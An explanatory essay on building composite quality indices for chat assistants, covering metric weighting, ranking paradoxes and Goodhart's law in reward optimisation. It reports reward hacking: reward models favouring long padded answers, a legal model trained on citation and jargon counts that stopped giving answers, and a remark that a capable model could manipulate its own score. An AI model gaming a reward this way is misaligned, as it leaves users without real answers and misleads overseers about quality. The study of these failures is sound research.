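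The correlation is strong, and it gave the team a score they could compute easily and train on directly. But all the versions learned from the same data and chose their words by the same method, so the result doesn't show that perplexity predicts quality once those things change. In fact, the researchers raised Meena's quality score from 72 to 79 by filtering its replies and tuning how it picked words. With a bad method of picking words, a model with a perplexity of 10.2 answered a question about why it liked the ocean with lines such as "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean."

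In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) trained Google's next chatbot at sizes of 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters, on far more text than its predecessor. They had concluded that a reply could be sensible and specific but still poor, such as answering "How do I throw a ball?" with advice to pick the ball up first and then throw it. They therefore added a third score, interestingness, for replies that were witty, insightful or likely to catch someone's attention, and averaged the three.

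Thoppilan and colleagues kept two other scores, safety and groundedness, out of the average. Safety was the share of replies that broke none of a list of rules, such as those against harmful suggestions and unfair bias. Among replies that made factual claims, groundedness was the share whose claims were supported by a known source. A reply can be false even if it is sensible, specific and interesting. Thoppilan and colleagues also kept the scores separate for a practical reason, because engineers can read the replies that did badly on safety and work out how to fix them. It is much harder to work out what to fix from a fall in a combined score.

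Larger models produced better conversation, as the Meena paper had predicted. Safety hardly improved with size, which Thoppilan and colleagues expected because a model trained only to predict text learns from unsafe text as well as safe text. Fine-tuning on crowd workers' labels did improve safety. The fine-tuned 137-billion-parameter model gave sensible replies 92.3% of the time, and the researchers estimated that matching this through size alone might take a model several orders of magnitude larger. The model also beat the crowd workers on interestingness, but this is a weak comparison because the workers weren't paid to be interesting. Better prediction therefore raised the qualities in Google's original index but did little for safety, which that index had left out.

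LaMDA's reported quality score gave equal weight to sensibleness, specificity and interestingness. When the software chose between candidate replies, it gave sensibleness three times the weight of either of the others, because the researchers had found that this worked well for all the metrics. In a hypothetical case, one candidate has predicted scores of 0.95 for sensibleness, 0.3 for specificity and 0.1 for interestingness, and another has 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3. Equal weights favour the second candidate, by 1.7 to 1.35, but the weights LaMDA used to choose replies favour the more sensible first one, by 3.25 to 3.1.

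### Getting the weights from users

Google did not claim that the equal weights in SSA came from evidence about what users value. A much older method does take its weights from users. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) considered two telephone systems for train times. One asked callers a yes-or-no question to confirm everything they said. It completed more requests correctly than the other, but its conversations were about twice as long. Earlier researchers had no way to tell whether the accuracy was worth the extra time.

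Walker and colleagues proposed asking users how satisfied they were and then using linear regression, which finds the weights that best predict satisfaction from the other measurements. They first converted each measurement to a z-score so that the weights would be comparable. In their worked example, with invented data for 16 users, the result was

$$\text{performance} = 0.40 \times \text{task success} - 0.78 \times \text{repairs}$$

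where repairs are the utterances spent on correcting misunderstandings. One standard deviation fewer repairs is worth nearly twice as much as one standard deviation more success. The careful system had the higher success rate but scored −0.44, and the quicker one scored 0.44. The regression dropped the total number of utterances, which was so closely tied to repairs (a correlation of 0.91) that it added almost nothing.

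Once a team has the weights, it can predict satisfaction without surveying anyone. Walker and colleagues warned against carrying the weights over to other systems or tasks. Even within one system, a regression on past conversations shows only which measurements were associated with satisfaction, so changing one of them may not make users more satisfied. The success measure was also crude, since it gave the same credit for finding a slow local train as for finding an express. According to the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), researchers still use the framework as a baseline, but modern chatbots are too complex for it to assess well.

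More recent work lets the weights vary from one conversation to another. Choi, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Multiple Metrics for Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Conversations*, trained a model to combine several automatic scores into a single reward. On two public sets of conversations, this improved the correlation with human ratings by 9.9% and 5.0%. However, a team can no longer tell from a short formula how large a gain in one score makes up for a loss in another.

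Any formula of this kind assumes that the quality of a conversation is the sum of its parts. Komma, Panyam Chandrasekarasastry and colleagues at Amazon tested this in *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023). Expert annotators judged whole conversations with a voice assistant and also labelled attributes such as whether the user reached their goal and how they seemed to feel. Some attributes were strongly related to the overall judgement, but the attributes together didn't fully account for it. A model trained on judgements of whole conversations also predicted quality better than methods that only added up features of single turns, and it generalised better to new subject areas.

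The Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) is an average over single replies, so it can be high even when the conversation as a whole goes badly. An assistant that asks five clarifying questions before setting an alarm will annoy the user, even if each question is sensible and specific.

### Two current indices

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the Epoch Capabilities Index are two widely quoted scores for current models. Both are meant to measure general capability more than conversation, but a team building a conversational index would face the same design choices.

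Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, chooses its weights by hand. Version 5.0.1 of its index has four categories, each worth a quarter of the total.

| Category | Tests and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt (hard subset) 10% |
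| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Most of these tests already give a percentage, but AA-Briefcase, in which models complete long business projects, gives a chess-style Elo rating. Artificial Analysis converts this rating linearly to a scale from 0 to 100, where a rating of 500 or below becomes 0 and a rating of 2,500 or above becomes 100. Within that range, a gain of 100 rating points adds 5 points to the test score and 0.75 points to the index. A model would have to complete about five more of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 to gain as much. If Artificial Analysis had used a range of 1,000 rating points instead of 2,000, the same gain would count double within that range, although the table would still list AA-Briefcase's weight as 15%.

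AA-Omniscience contributes 10% of the index for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations, which are made-up answers. If a new version of a model is one percentage point more accurate but its hallucination rate is two points higher, its index score stays the same. A hospital choosing an assistant would presumably want to weight the two differently.

Some of the tests have much stricter scoring rules than the index itself. In AutomationBench-AA, which simulates office software, a model gets nothing for a task if it breaks something it should have left alone. GDP.pdf gives credit for a task only if the answer meets every criterion. These rules work like a minimum, since one failure loses all the credit for a task. The index as a whole is an arithmetic mean, so a model can make up for weak science with strong coding. *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) lists Mistral Large 4's category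 scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general, which give an overall score of 26.0. A model with 26 in all four categories would get the same overall score, but a geometric mean would give Mistral's model about 23.7.

Artificial Analysis also revises the list of tests. The version it launched in January 2026 was deliberately harder, and VentureBeat reported that the top models scored 50 or below on it. In September, Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the best models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart, and doubled the weight on private test material to 40%. These revisions keep the index useful for comparing current models, but Raschka points out that a difference between scores from two versions may come from the tests as well as the models.

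Epoch AI, a research group, instead estimates how much each test should count from the results themselves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, which resembles the statistics behind school examinations in which pupils sit different papers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

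where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score on WeirdML goes from 39% to 59%, and on ARC-AGI from 25% to 72%.

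Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, looking for values that fit the observed scores. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as each has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. This lets readers compare models released years apart, which is hard with an index whose tests keep changing. As a side effect, a model's score can shift when Epoch AI adds results for other models.

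Epoch AI says that a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That depends heavily on the choice of curve, since a different curve could keep the models in the same order but change the gaps between them. Epoch AI also says that benchmarks with more signal get more weight, where "signal" means information about the one capability that the benchmarks share. If it added a test of tact, and tact had little to do with coding or mathematics, the test would probably get a shallow slope in the fit and barely affect the index. The method also needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks scored by Elo rating, the form in which many public votes on chat models are reported.

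### When the weights decide the winner

A model that scores higher than another on every measure ranks above it under any positive weights. In live conversations, for example, an older chatbot called Mitsuku beat DialoGPT on both sensibleness (72% to 57%) and specificity (40% to 39%). The weights affect which of two models ranks higher only when each is better on at least one measure, which is common among models that are close overall.

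*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) measured how often changing the weights changes the leader on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six tests for 4,576 models. With randomly drawn weights, the top model changed in 38% of trials. The leader under equal weights ranked only 441st on the mathematics test, though that was still in the top tenth.

They also found that two of the six tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. An average that includes both in effect counts one ability twice, whatever the official weights are. The same could easily happen with conversation scores, for example if a team averaged HumT and its companion score for social closeness as separate qualities.

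When two scores pull in opposite directions, no set of weights can make an index represent both well. If their correlation is $\rho$, the highest correlation that a weighted average can have with both at once is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

Among 188 models that Sha and Zhao analysed separately, scores on a mathematics test and a reasoning test had a correlation of −0.64, so no single index could have a correlation above 0.42 with both. Across all 4,576 models the correlation was positive, because larger models tended to do better on both tests. For the synthetic assistant voices, ratings for human-likeness and fit had a correlation of −0.44, which puts the limit at about 0.53. An index averaging those two ratings would therefore be a poor guide to either.

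Other indices are much steadier. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI research agents, has several adjustable settings in its scoring formula. Changing them barely altered the order of 16 agents, with rank correlations of at least 0.976 against the default. The agents that did switch places usually had very close scores. A team can find out in an afternoon whether its own index is steady by changing the weights and seeing whether the winner changes. The same check is worth running on the weights in a training reward.

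### Rankings that contradict themselves

A team might try to avoid rescaling by using only each test's ranking of the models. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) compare this to an election in which the models are candidates and the tests are voters. They call a benchmark ordinal if it combines rankings and cardinal if it combines scores.

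Majority voting is the obvious way to combine rankings, and it can go in circles. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example from a test of formal logic, with three models ranked by accuracy, speed and brevity:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

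GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity, so the comparisons form a cycle with no overall winner. Gordienko and colleagues looked for such cycles in the 57 subjects of the same benchmark, using measures of accuracy and efficiency, and found them in 51.

Averaging each model's ranks removes the cycles, but adding a model can then reverse the order of two others. On a history test, Claude 3 Opus was third of 15 models by average rank, ahead of GPT-3.5. Gordienko and colleagues then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude down a place on speed but not GPT-3.5. This put GPT-3.5 ahead by average rank, although neither model had changed. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

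The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no clever rule can fix this in general. With at least three models and two tests, a method of combining rankings can't meet all of the following conditions:

- It gives a consistent overall ranking for every possible set of test rankings.
- If every test puts model A above model B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single test always decides the result.
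- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tests order A and B.

Arrow's theorem covers ordinal methods. An average of actual scores on a fixed scale can meet the last condition in spirit, since adding a weak model doesn't change the other models' scores. But the average depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so the choice of scale matters again. Zhang and Hardt tested seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. In both groups, the more the tests in a benchmark disagreed about which models were best, the more its overall ranking moved after changes to the models or metrics that should have been irrelevant, such as adding weak models. This is awkward for anyone scoring conversation, because accuracy, warmth and brevity are combined precisely because they measure different things.

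Gordienko and colleagues are more hopeful, because real tests don't produce every possible set of rankings. Majority voting produces no cycles if the models can be placed along a line so that each metric ranks models highest at one point and lower the further they are from it on either side. Suppose the line runs from small, fast models to large, accurate ones. A speed metric would peak at one end, an accuracy metric at the other, and a metric that balances the two somewhere in the middle. They checked 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on the 57 subjects, and the pattern held for every subject in 1,426 of them. A team that wants to rank its models by majority therefore has to check its own scores first.

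## Why a good proxy fails when it is optimised

Suppose a team's index has sensible weights and gives a steady ranking, and that among the twenty models the team has already trained, those with higher scores hold better conversations. The obvious next step is to train a model that scores even higher.

A score that correlates with quality among existing models may stop tracking quality in models optimised for it. Optimisation produces models unlike the existing ones, because the team is trying to reach a score that none of them has reached, and a correlation in one group of models need not hold in another.

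People sometimes overstate this conclusion. The correlation may well hold, and the argument doesn't show how far a team can go before the correlation breaks. Goodhart hedged similarly in 1975, writing about monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The blunter and better-known wording, about measures that become targets, came later. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) credit it to Keith Hoskin and to Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it.

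### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways the link between a score and a goal can break. Several can affect the same product at once.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise and happens with every imperfect score. If a team has an LLM judge grade 200 conversations from each of 100 versions of an assistant, the version with the highest score is probably good, but it probably also had an easy set of conversations, because choosing the top score selects for luck as well as quality.

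Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches a region where the score relates to quality differently than before. Suppose raters compared answers of 50 to 300 words and usually preferred the longer one. A reward model may learn that longer is better, and training may then produce answers of 1,500 words, which no rater would want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also use answer length as their example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and mention having seen trained models write very long answers where a short one was better. Sometimes the relationship changes abruptly. A voice assistant seems more natural as its delay shrinks from two seconds to a fifth of a second, but if it starts any earlier it interrupts the user.

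In causal Goodhart, the score is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it, so a team can raise the score without improving quality. Well-informed answers tend to be long because they contain more information, so length can be correlated with quality even if adding words never improves an answer. Padding then raises a score that rewards length but does nothing for the user. The rubric that gave credit when "the user explicitly thanks the assistant" has the same weakness. A team could make the assistant end every reply with "Did that help?", and more users would say thank you even though the conversations were no better.

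In adversarial Goodhart, someone else with their own aims reacts to the score. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A contractor that earns more when its training data raises a chatbot's index has a reason to supply data that resembles the index's test questions. A sufficiently capable model could also manipulate its own score. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

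### The best of 100 candidates

Suppose the quality of candidate models follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the index equals quality plus independent noise of the same size. The standard deviation of the index is then √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring of 100 candidates looks about 3.5 units better than average on the index.

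To find how much of that lead is real, the team can use a formula that Gao and colleagues give for this case. If a candidate's score is $s$ units above average, its expected quality above average is

$$s \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

The two variances are equal here, so half of the lead is real and the winner is about 1.8 units better than average. The same calculation works for other numbers of candidates.

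| Candidates | Winner's score above average | Winner's quality above average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The gap between the two columns widens as the search gets larger, but quality keeps rising. The team will be disappointed by its winner but would still be right to choose it. If the team could have measured quality directly, the best of 100 would have been 2.5 units better than average, so the noise makes the winner about 0.7 units worse.

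A more accurate index makes the winner look less impressive. With half as much noise, the top-scoring of 100 candidates scores only 2.8 units above average, and its true quality is 2.2 units above average. A team that compares two indices by the size of the improvement each one shows could therefore pick the less accurate one.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest kind to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy a score is can discount it. In the example, the team halves the lead. It can also test the winner again on new conversations, which removes the luck. A second test doesn't help if the error repeats, as it will if the LLM judge gives higher scores to bullet points.

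### Measuring the rise and fall

Normally distributed noise that is independent of quality can't make quality fall while the score rises. Developers had often seen quality fall as the score rose in RLHF, but measuring this carefully would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a model in place of human judges.

The researchers took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to judge 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth of the judgements for testing, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Each smaller model was a proxy for the gold model, just as an ordinary reward model is a proxy for human raters. The researchers could then optimise an assistant's answers against a proxy and check the gold score at every stage with almost no extra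 effort.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, the assistant writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the assistant itself. The other method was reinforcement learning, mostly without the usual penalty for drift. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as the proxy score went on climbing. These formulas fitted the gold score well:

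$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

$R$ is the average gold score, which starts at 0. The distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised answers and the original assistant's. The researchers fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the gain per unit of distance and $\beta$ determines how quickly that gain shrinks. The reinforcement learning formula breaks down very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

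For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Choosing the best of 100 answers gives a divergence of about 3.6 and a distance $d$ of 1.9, while choosing the best of 60,000 gives 10 and 3.2. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2 (invented values), the peak would be at a distance of 2.5, or about the best of 1,400 answers. The whole gain would disappear at a distance of 5, which would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. With figures like these, best-of-$n$ would be fairly safe because generating enough answers to erase the gain would be impractical.

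Nothing similar slows reinforcement learning, since every step starts from the model the previous step produced. It also uses much more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so knowing a safe divergence for one method is little help in choosing one for the other. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods by proxy score instead of divergence, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

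The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still predicted the gold score when they tested it on up to 60,000. They attribute the shortfall in $\alpha$ mainly to regressional Goodhart, and the decline described by $\beta$ mainly to extremal Goodhart, as the answers become unlike those the proxy was trained on.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline was gentler. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The commonly used penalty for drift stopped the model from moving as far, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may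 depend on their training settings.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the gold model, which labelled the data, may itself be wrong about what people want. The experiment only shows how badly a reward model can copy the gold model's judgements. Human raters sometimes choose an answer that only looks correct, and an assistant trained on their choices can do damage that this experiment would not detect. The gold and proxy models were also built alike, so they may have shared mistakes that a person would have caught.

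Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the approach with newer models to find out how the number of comparisons limits the gain. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and it labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to prompts taken from Arena. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, the gain grew roughly in proportion to

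$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)}$$

The smaller of $\ln M$ and $K$ limits the gain. Allowing more divergence than the data can support brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\ln M$, which raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 41%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar decline with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the assistant directly on the comparisons. It is less clear whether larger assistants are more at risk. Gao and colleagues tried two sizes and found that the gold score peaked at nearly the same distance for both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a later experiment with direct training in which a model of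 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one of 1 billion. Neither comparison covers enough sizes to establish a trend.

### Qualities the index leaves out

A score can also fail because it omits something people care about. Google's original index for Meena left out safety and truth, and every other index of conversational quality leaves something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out what happens to the omitted qualities when a powerful optimiser raises the measured ones.

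Their example is a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. In the model, users' limited attention means that the squares of the four numbers can add up to no more than 100. The best possible system has 5 of each, for a total of 20.

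Well-being is hard to measure, so the designers optimise only revenue and engagement quality. If no quality can drop below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each measured quality and none of the others, for a total of about 14. In the simulation, true value rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. The same thing happened whichever two qualities the designers chose to measure.

The general result rests on these assumptions:

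- True value increases with every quality, and the proxy increases with every quality it includes.
- The qualities compete for limited resources, so once those are used up, one quality can rise only if another falls.
- The optimiser continues until the proxy is as high as it can go.

If the process settles, every omitted quality ends at its lowest possible level. Suppose one were still above that level. Reducing it would free resources that the optimiser could use to raise a quality in the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

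In a chat assistant, the limited resource might be the length of an answer, the user's patience or the model's capacity. If the length is limited, for example, fifty words of reassurance leave fifty fewer words for explaining a drug's side effects.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved a stronger theorem, that true value falls below any chosen level if two more conditions hold. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Second, at least one omitted quality must be able to become bad enough to bring true value below it.

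The second condition is important, as Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*. In a chat version of his example, value is warmth plus accuracy, neither can be negative, and $2^{\text{warmth}} + 2^{\text{accuracy}}$ can't exceed 20. Optimising warmth alone raises it to about 4.25 and reduces accuracy to zero. If the assistant started with 3 of each, its total value falls from 6 to about 4.25, but if it started with 2 of each, its total value rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, despite the lost accuracy.

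Neth proposes a condition under which completely optimising an index must leave a team worse off than when it started. The condition holds if the current product has some of a quality that the index omits, and any possible product with the minimum of that quality would be worse than the current one. A team can check this for each quality missing from its index. Omitting truthfulness is dangerous because an assistant that was never truthful would be worse than today's, however warm it was. An assistant that never made jokes might still be an improvement, so the condition may not hold for humour.

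The theorem describes the end point of optimisation but not how quickly training reaches it, and real training stops long before every trade-off has been made. The omitted qualities also may not compete with the measured ones. For example, safety hardly changed as Google's larger models became more sensible and specific. The theorem is therefore much more useful as a warning about strong optimisation of a fixed index than as a forecast for one round of training.

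### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward combined counts of citations, legal jargon and words. The researchers rescaled each count, limited extreme values, and weighted the three at 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. The reward did not measure whether the response answered the question or whether the answer was correct.

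They tested the model on 320 new questions before and after training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Replies with a yes or no in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Average number of citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The reward rose steadily during training, while accuracy collapsed because the model had mostly stopped giving an answer. In the 35 or so replies with an answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. This might mean that the model had kept its legal ability, but 35 replies are too few to be sure, and a smaller test during training suggested the opposite.

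Sahoo and Shenk describe the trained model as noncommittal, like a lawyer who talks at length without taking a position. Another explanation, which they can't rule out, is that the software cut off many replies before the answer. Replies had a limit of 256 tokens, and the instructions said the yes or no should come last. By the end of training, replies filled the whole limit. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help separate the two explanations, but they haven't done this yet.

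Either way, the case closely resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The 256 tokens were the limited resource, and the reward increased with length but left out the answer line, which also used tokens. A penalty for drift during training didn't prevent the collapse. Sahoo and Shenk estimate that they would have had to add a reward of more than about 2 for correctness to make a bare correct answer competitive, because a reply of only "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 and the average reply late in training scored about 1.

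The researchers' warning system also failed. They had designed a score from 0 to 1 to detect replies that merely looked lawyerly, but it depended mostly on length, which training had pushed to the limit. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.98 and could no longer distinguish one reply from another. A check on whether case names had a plausible form was no better, since all twelve names it found in a sample of the trained model's replies passed.

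The experiment shows how quickly a quality can disappear when the metric leaves it out, but the proxy wasn't a good one to begin with. Even before training, replies that looked more lawyerly were slightly less likely to be correct. The study also used only one model and one training run.

### When to stop

If quality rises before it falls, a team could stop optimising at the peak. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied how often this peak occurs and whether a team can find it without seeing the true reward.

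Researchers used small simulated worlds, such as grids in which a program moves from square to square, where they could calculate every result. For each world, they chose a true reward and a series of proxies at varying distances from it, then optimised each proxy increasingly hard. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, which shows that the fall is common but not universal. The percentage depends on how the researchers generated the proxies, so it isn't an estimate of the risk for chat assistants.

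Their explanation is geometric. Each possible way of behaving is a point inside a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true one, moving straight along it increases both rewards. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid and has to follow it. Moving along the face still raises the proxy, but it may lower the true reward. This is more likely when the path meets more faces and when the angle between the two directions is larger.

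The stopping rule follows from this picture. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle the team thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. At each step, the team divides the gain in the proxy by the change in behaviour, and stops when the result falls below $\sin\theta$ times the steepest possible rate. If $\theta$ is 30 degrees, the team stops once the gain per unit of change falls below half the steepest rate. If $\theta$ is 90 degrees, the proxy gives no guidance and the team should stop immediately.

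The rule prevented a fall in every case, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. This is because it stops as soon as *any* true reward within the angle could start to fall, even if most of the others would still be rising. Such caution makes sense for a system that must not get worse, but it would be a poor choice for a team making small changes that it can easily undo.

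A chat team can't apply the rule directly, because it has no reliable estimate of the angle and can't list all the ways an assistant might behave. It can instead stop optimising when a separate measure of quality, such as fresh human ratings, begins to fall. The penalty for drift is a cruder way to stop early, and in the experiments by Gao and colleagues it affected the gold score mainly by acting as early stopping.

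### When pushing a score keeps helping

Failure is not inevitable. Most of the simulated cases had no fall, and the curves for reward models begin with a real gain, which is the part a careful team uses. We can state fairly precisely when raising a score remains worthwhile.

However hard a score is optimised, the damage is limited if the score is never far wrong. Suppose it is within 3 points of true quality for every answer the model could write. The answer with the highest score is then at most 6 points worse than the best possible one, because the score can overrate the first by at most 3 points and underrate the second by at most 3. It is hard to confirm that a score meets this condition, because a team can check its errors only on answers it already has, and optimisation searches for new ones.

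When errors have no fixed limit, the damage depends on how common very large ones are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a score that equals the goal plus an independent error. If the errors are normally distributed, very large ones are extremely rare, and the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates shrinks towards zero very slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case, which includes the best-of-100 example, "benign" because the goal keeps rising even as the correlation fades.

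The result is different if errors follow a power law, in which huge errors are rare but not negligible, and the largest errors outweigh the extremes of the goal. The candidates with the highest scores then score high almost entirely because of error, and among them a higher score can even mean a worse result. A reward model that gives an enormous reward to a few meaningless strings would behave like this. For errors with such thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that a team whose score has a correlation of 0.99 with quality should select from no narrower a group than the top 14%. To pick safely from the top 1%, the score would need a correlation of 0.99995.

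No conversational score comes close to that figure, so if thick tails were the norm, even choosing the best of 100 would be reckless. The results of Aouad and colleagues are more encouraging, because their reward models behaved much like a noisy choice among normally distributed options. But their judge was another model, and Majka and El-Mhamdi still list measuring tails in real applications as future work. Until someone measures them for chat assistants, a high correlation on existing answers is less reassuring than it appears.

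Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the qualities a proxy omits stay fixed, and the proxy values the remaining qualities correctly, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is the reasoning behind constraints, such as a minimum accuracy for every version. They also showed that optimising in small steps helps if the proxy contains the qualities that currently matter most and the optimiser doesn't waste resources. After each step, the team has to reconsider which qualities those are. Neth objects that this requires measuring the qualities that were too hard to measure in the first place.

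Fresh judgements also extend the useful range, because a new reward model can learn from the kind of answers the assistant now writes. Gao and colleagues calculated that if a team divides the same total distance into $k$ rounds and retrains the reward model for each, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \ln k$. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, and the retraining does not reduce the loss from ordinary noise.

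Neth's most practical suggestion is to optimise the best available proxy, stop when true quality starts to fall, and then build a better proxy. The team only needs to notice whether true quality is improving or declining, not measure it exactly. Even that can be difficult when the harm is delayed. Someone who gets a confident but wrong answer about a medicine may press thumbs-up straight away and discover the mistake weeks later.

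## What happened when companies trained on users' reactions

Companies have trained on reactions such as a thumbs-up because these are easy to collect in large numbers, even though they miss harms that appear weeks later. Meta has published detailed accounts of two such programmes. In one, it trained its general assistant, Meta AI, to receive more heart emojis. In the other, it spent more than a year developing AI characters that people would chat with more often and for longer. Both programmes improved the metrics they targeted, and Meta's researchers also reported much of what went wrong.

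### Why Meta chose hearts

Paid raters follow guidelines that researchers write, so their preferences may differ from those of the people who use the product. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, therefore looked for a reaction from users themselves. In Meta AI, a user can hold a finger on a reply and select a heart. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, but Meta AI has enough traffic that the researchers still collected 100,000 examples.

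They also wanted a reaction that correlated with long-term satisfaction. For new users, they compared reactions on the first day with whether those users were still active between 8 and 14 days later. After controlling for factors such as the number of prompts each person had sent, they found that users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and a higher share of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. For someone with an even chance of staying, 8% higher odds means a chance of about 52% instead of 50%. The link is small and may not be causal, since people who enjoy talking to chatbots probably give more hearts and come back more.

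The researchers then trained a small Llama 3 model to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart. They used a million examples and raised the proportion with hearts to 10%, because at the natural rate the model would have seen very few. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, although most people who like a reply don't react to it. Given one reply that got a heart and one that didn't, the reward model still scored the first higher about 85% of the time.

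However, the reward model had learned a narrow signal, because users tended to give hearts to warm, encouraging replies, often at the end of a conversation. The model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart when an assistant refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely reduced the problem with refusals, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to offset it.

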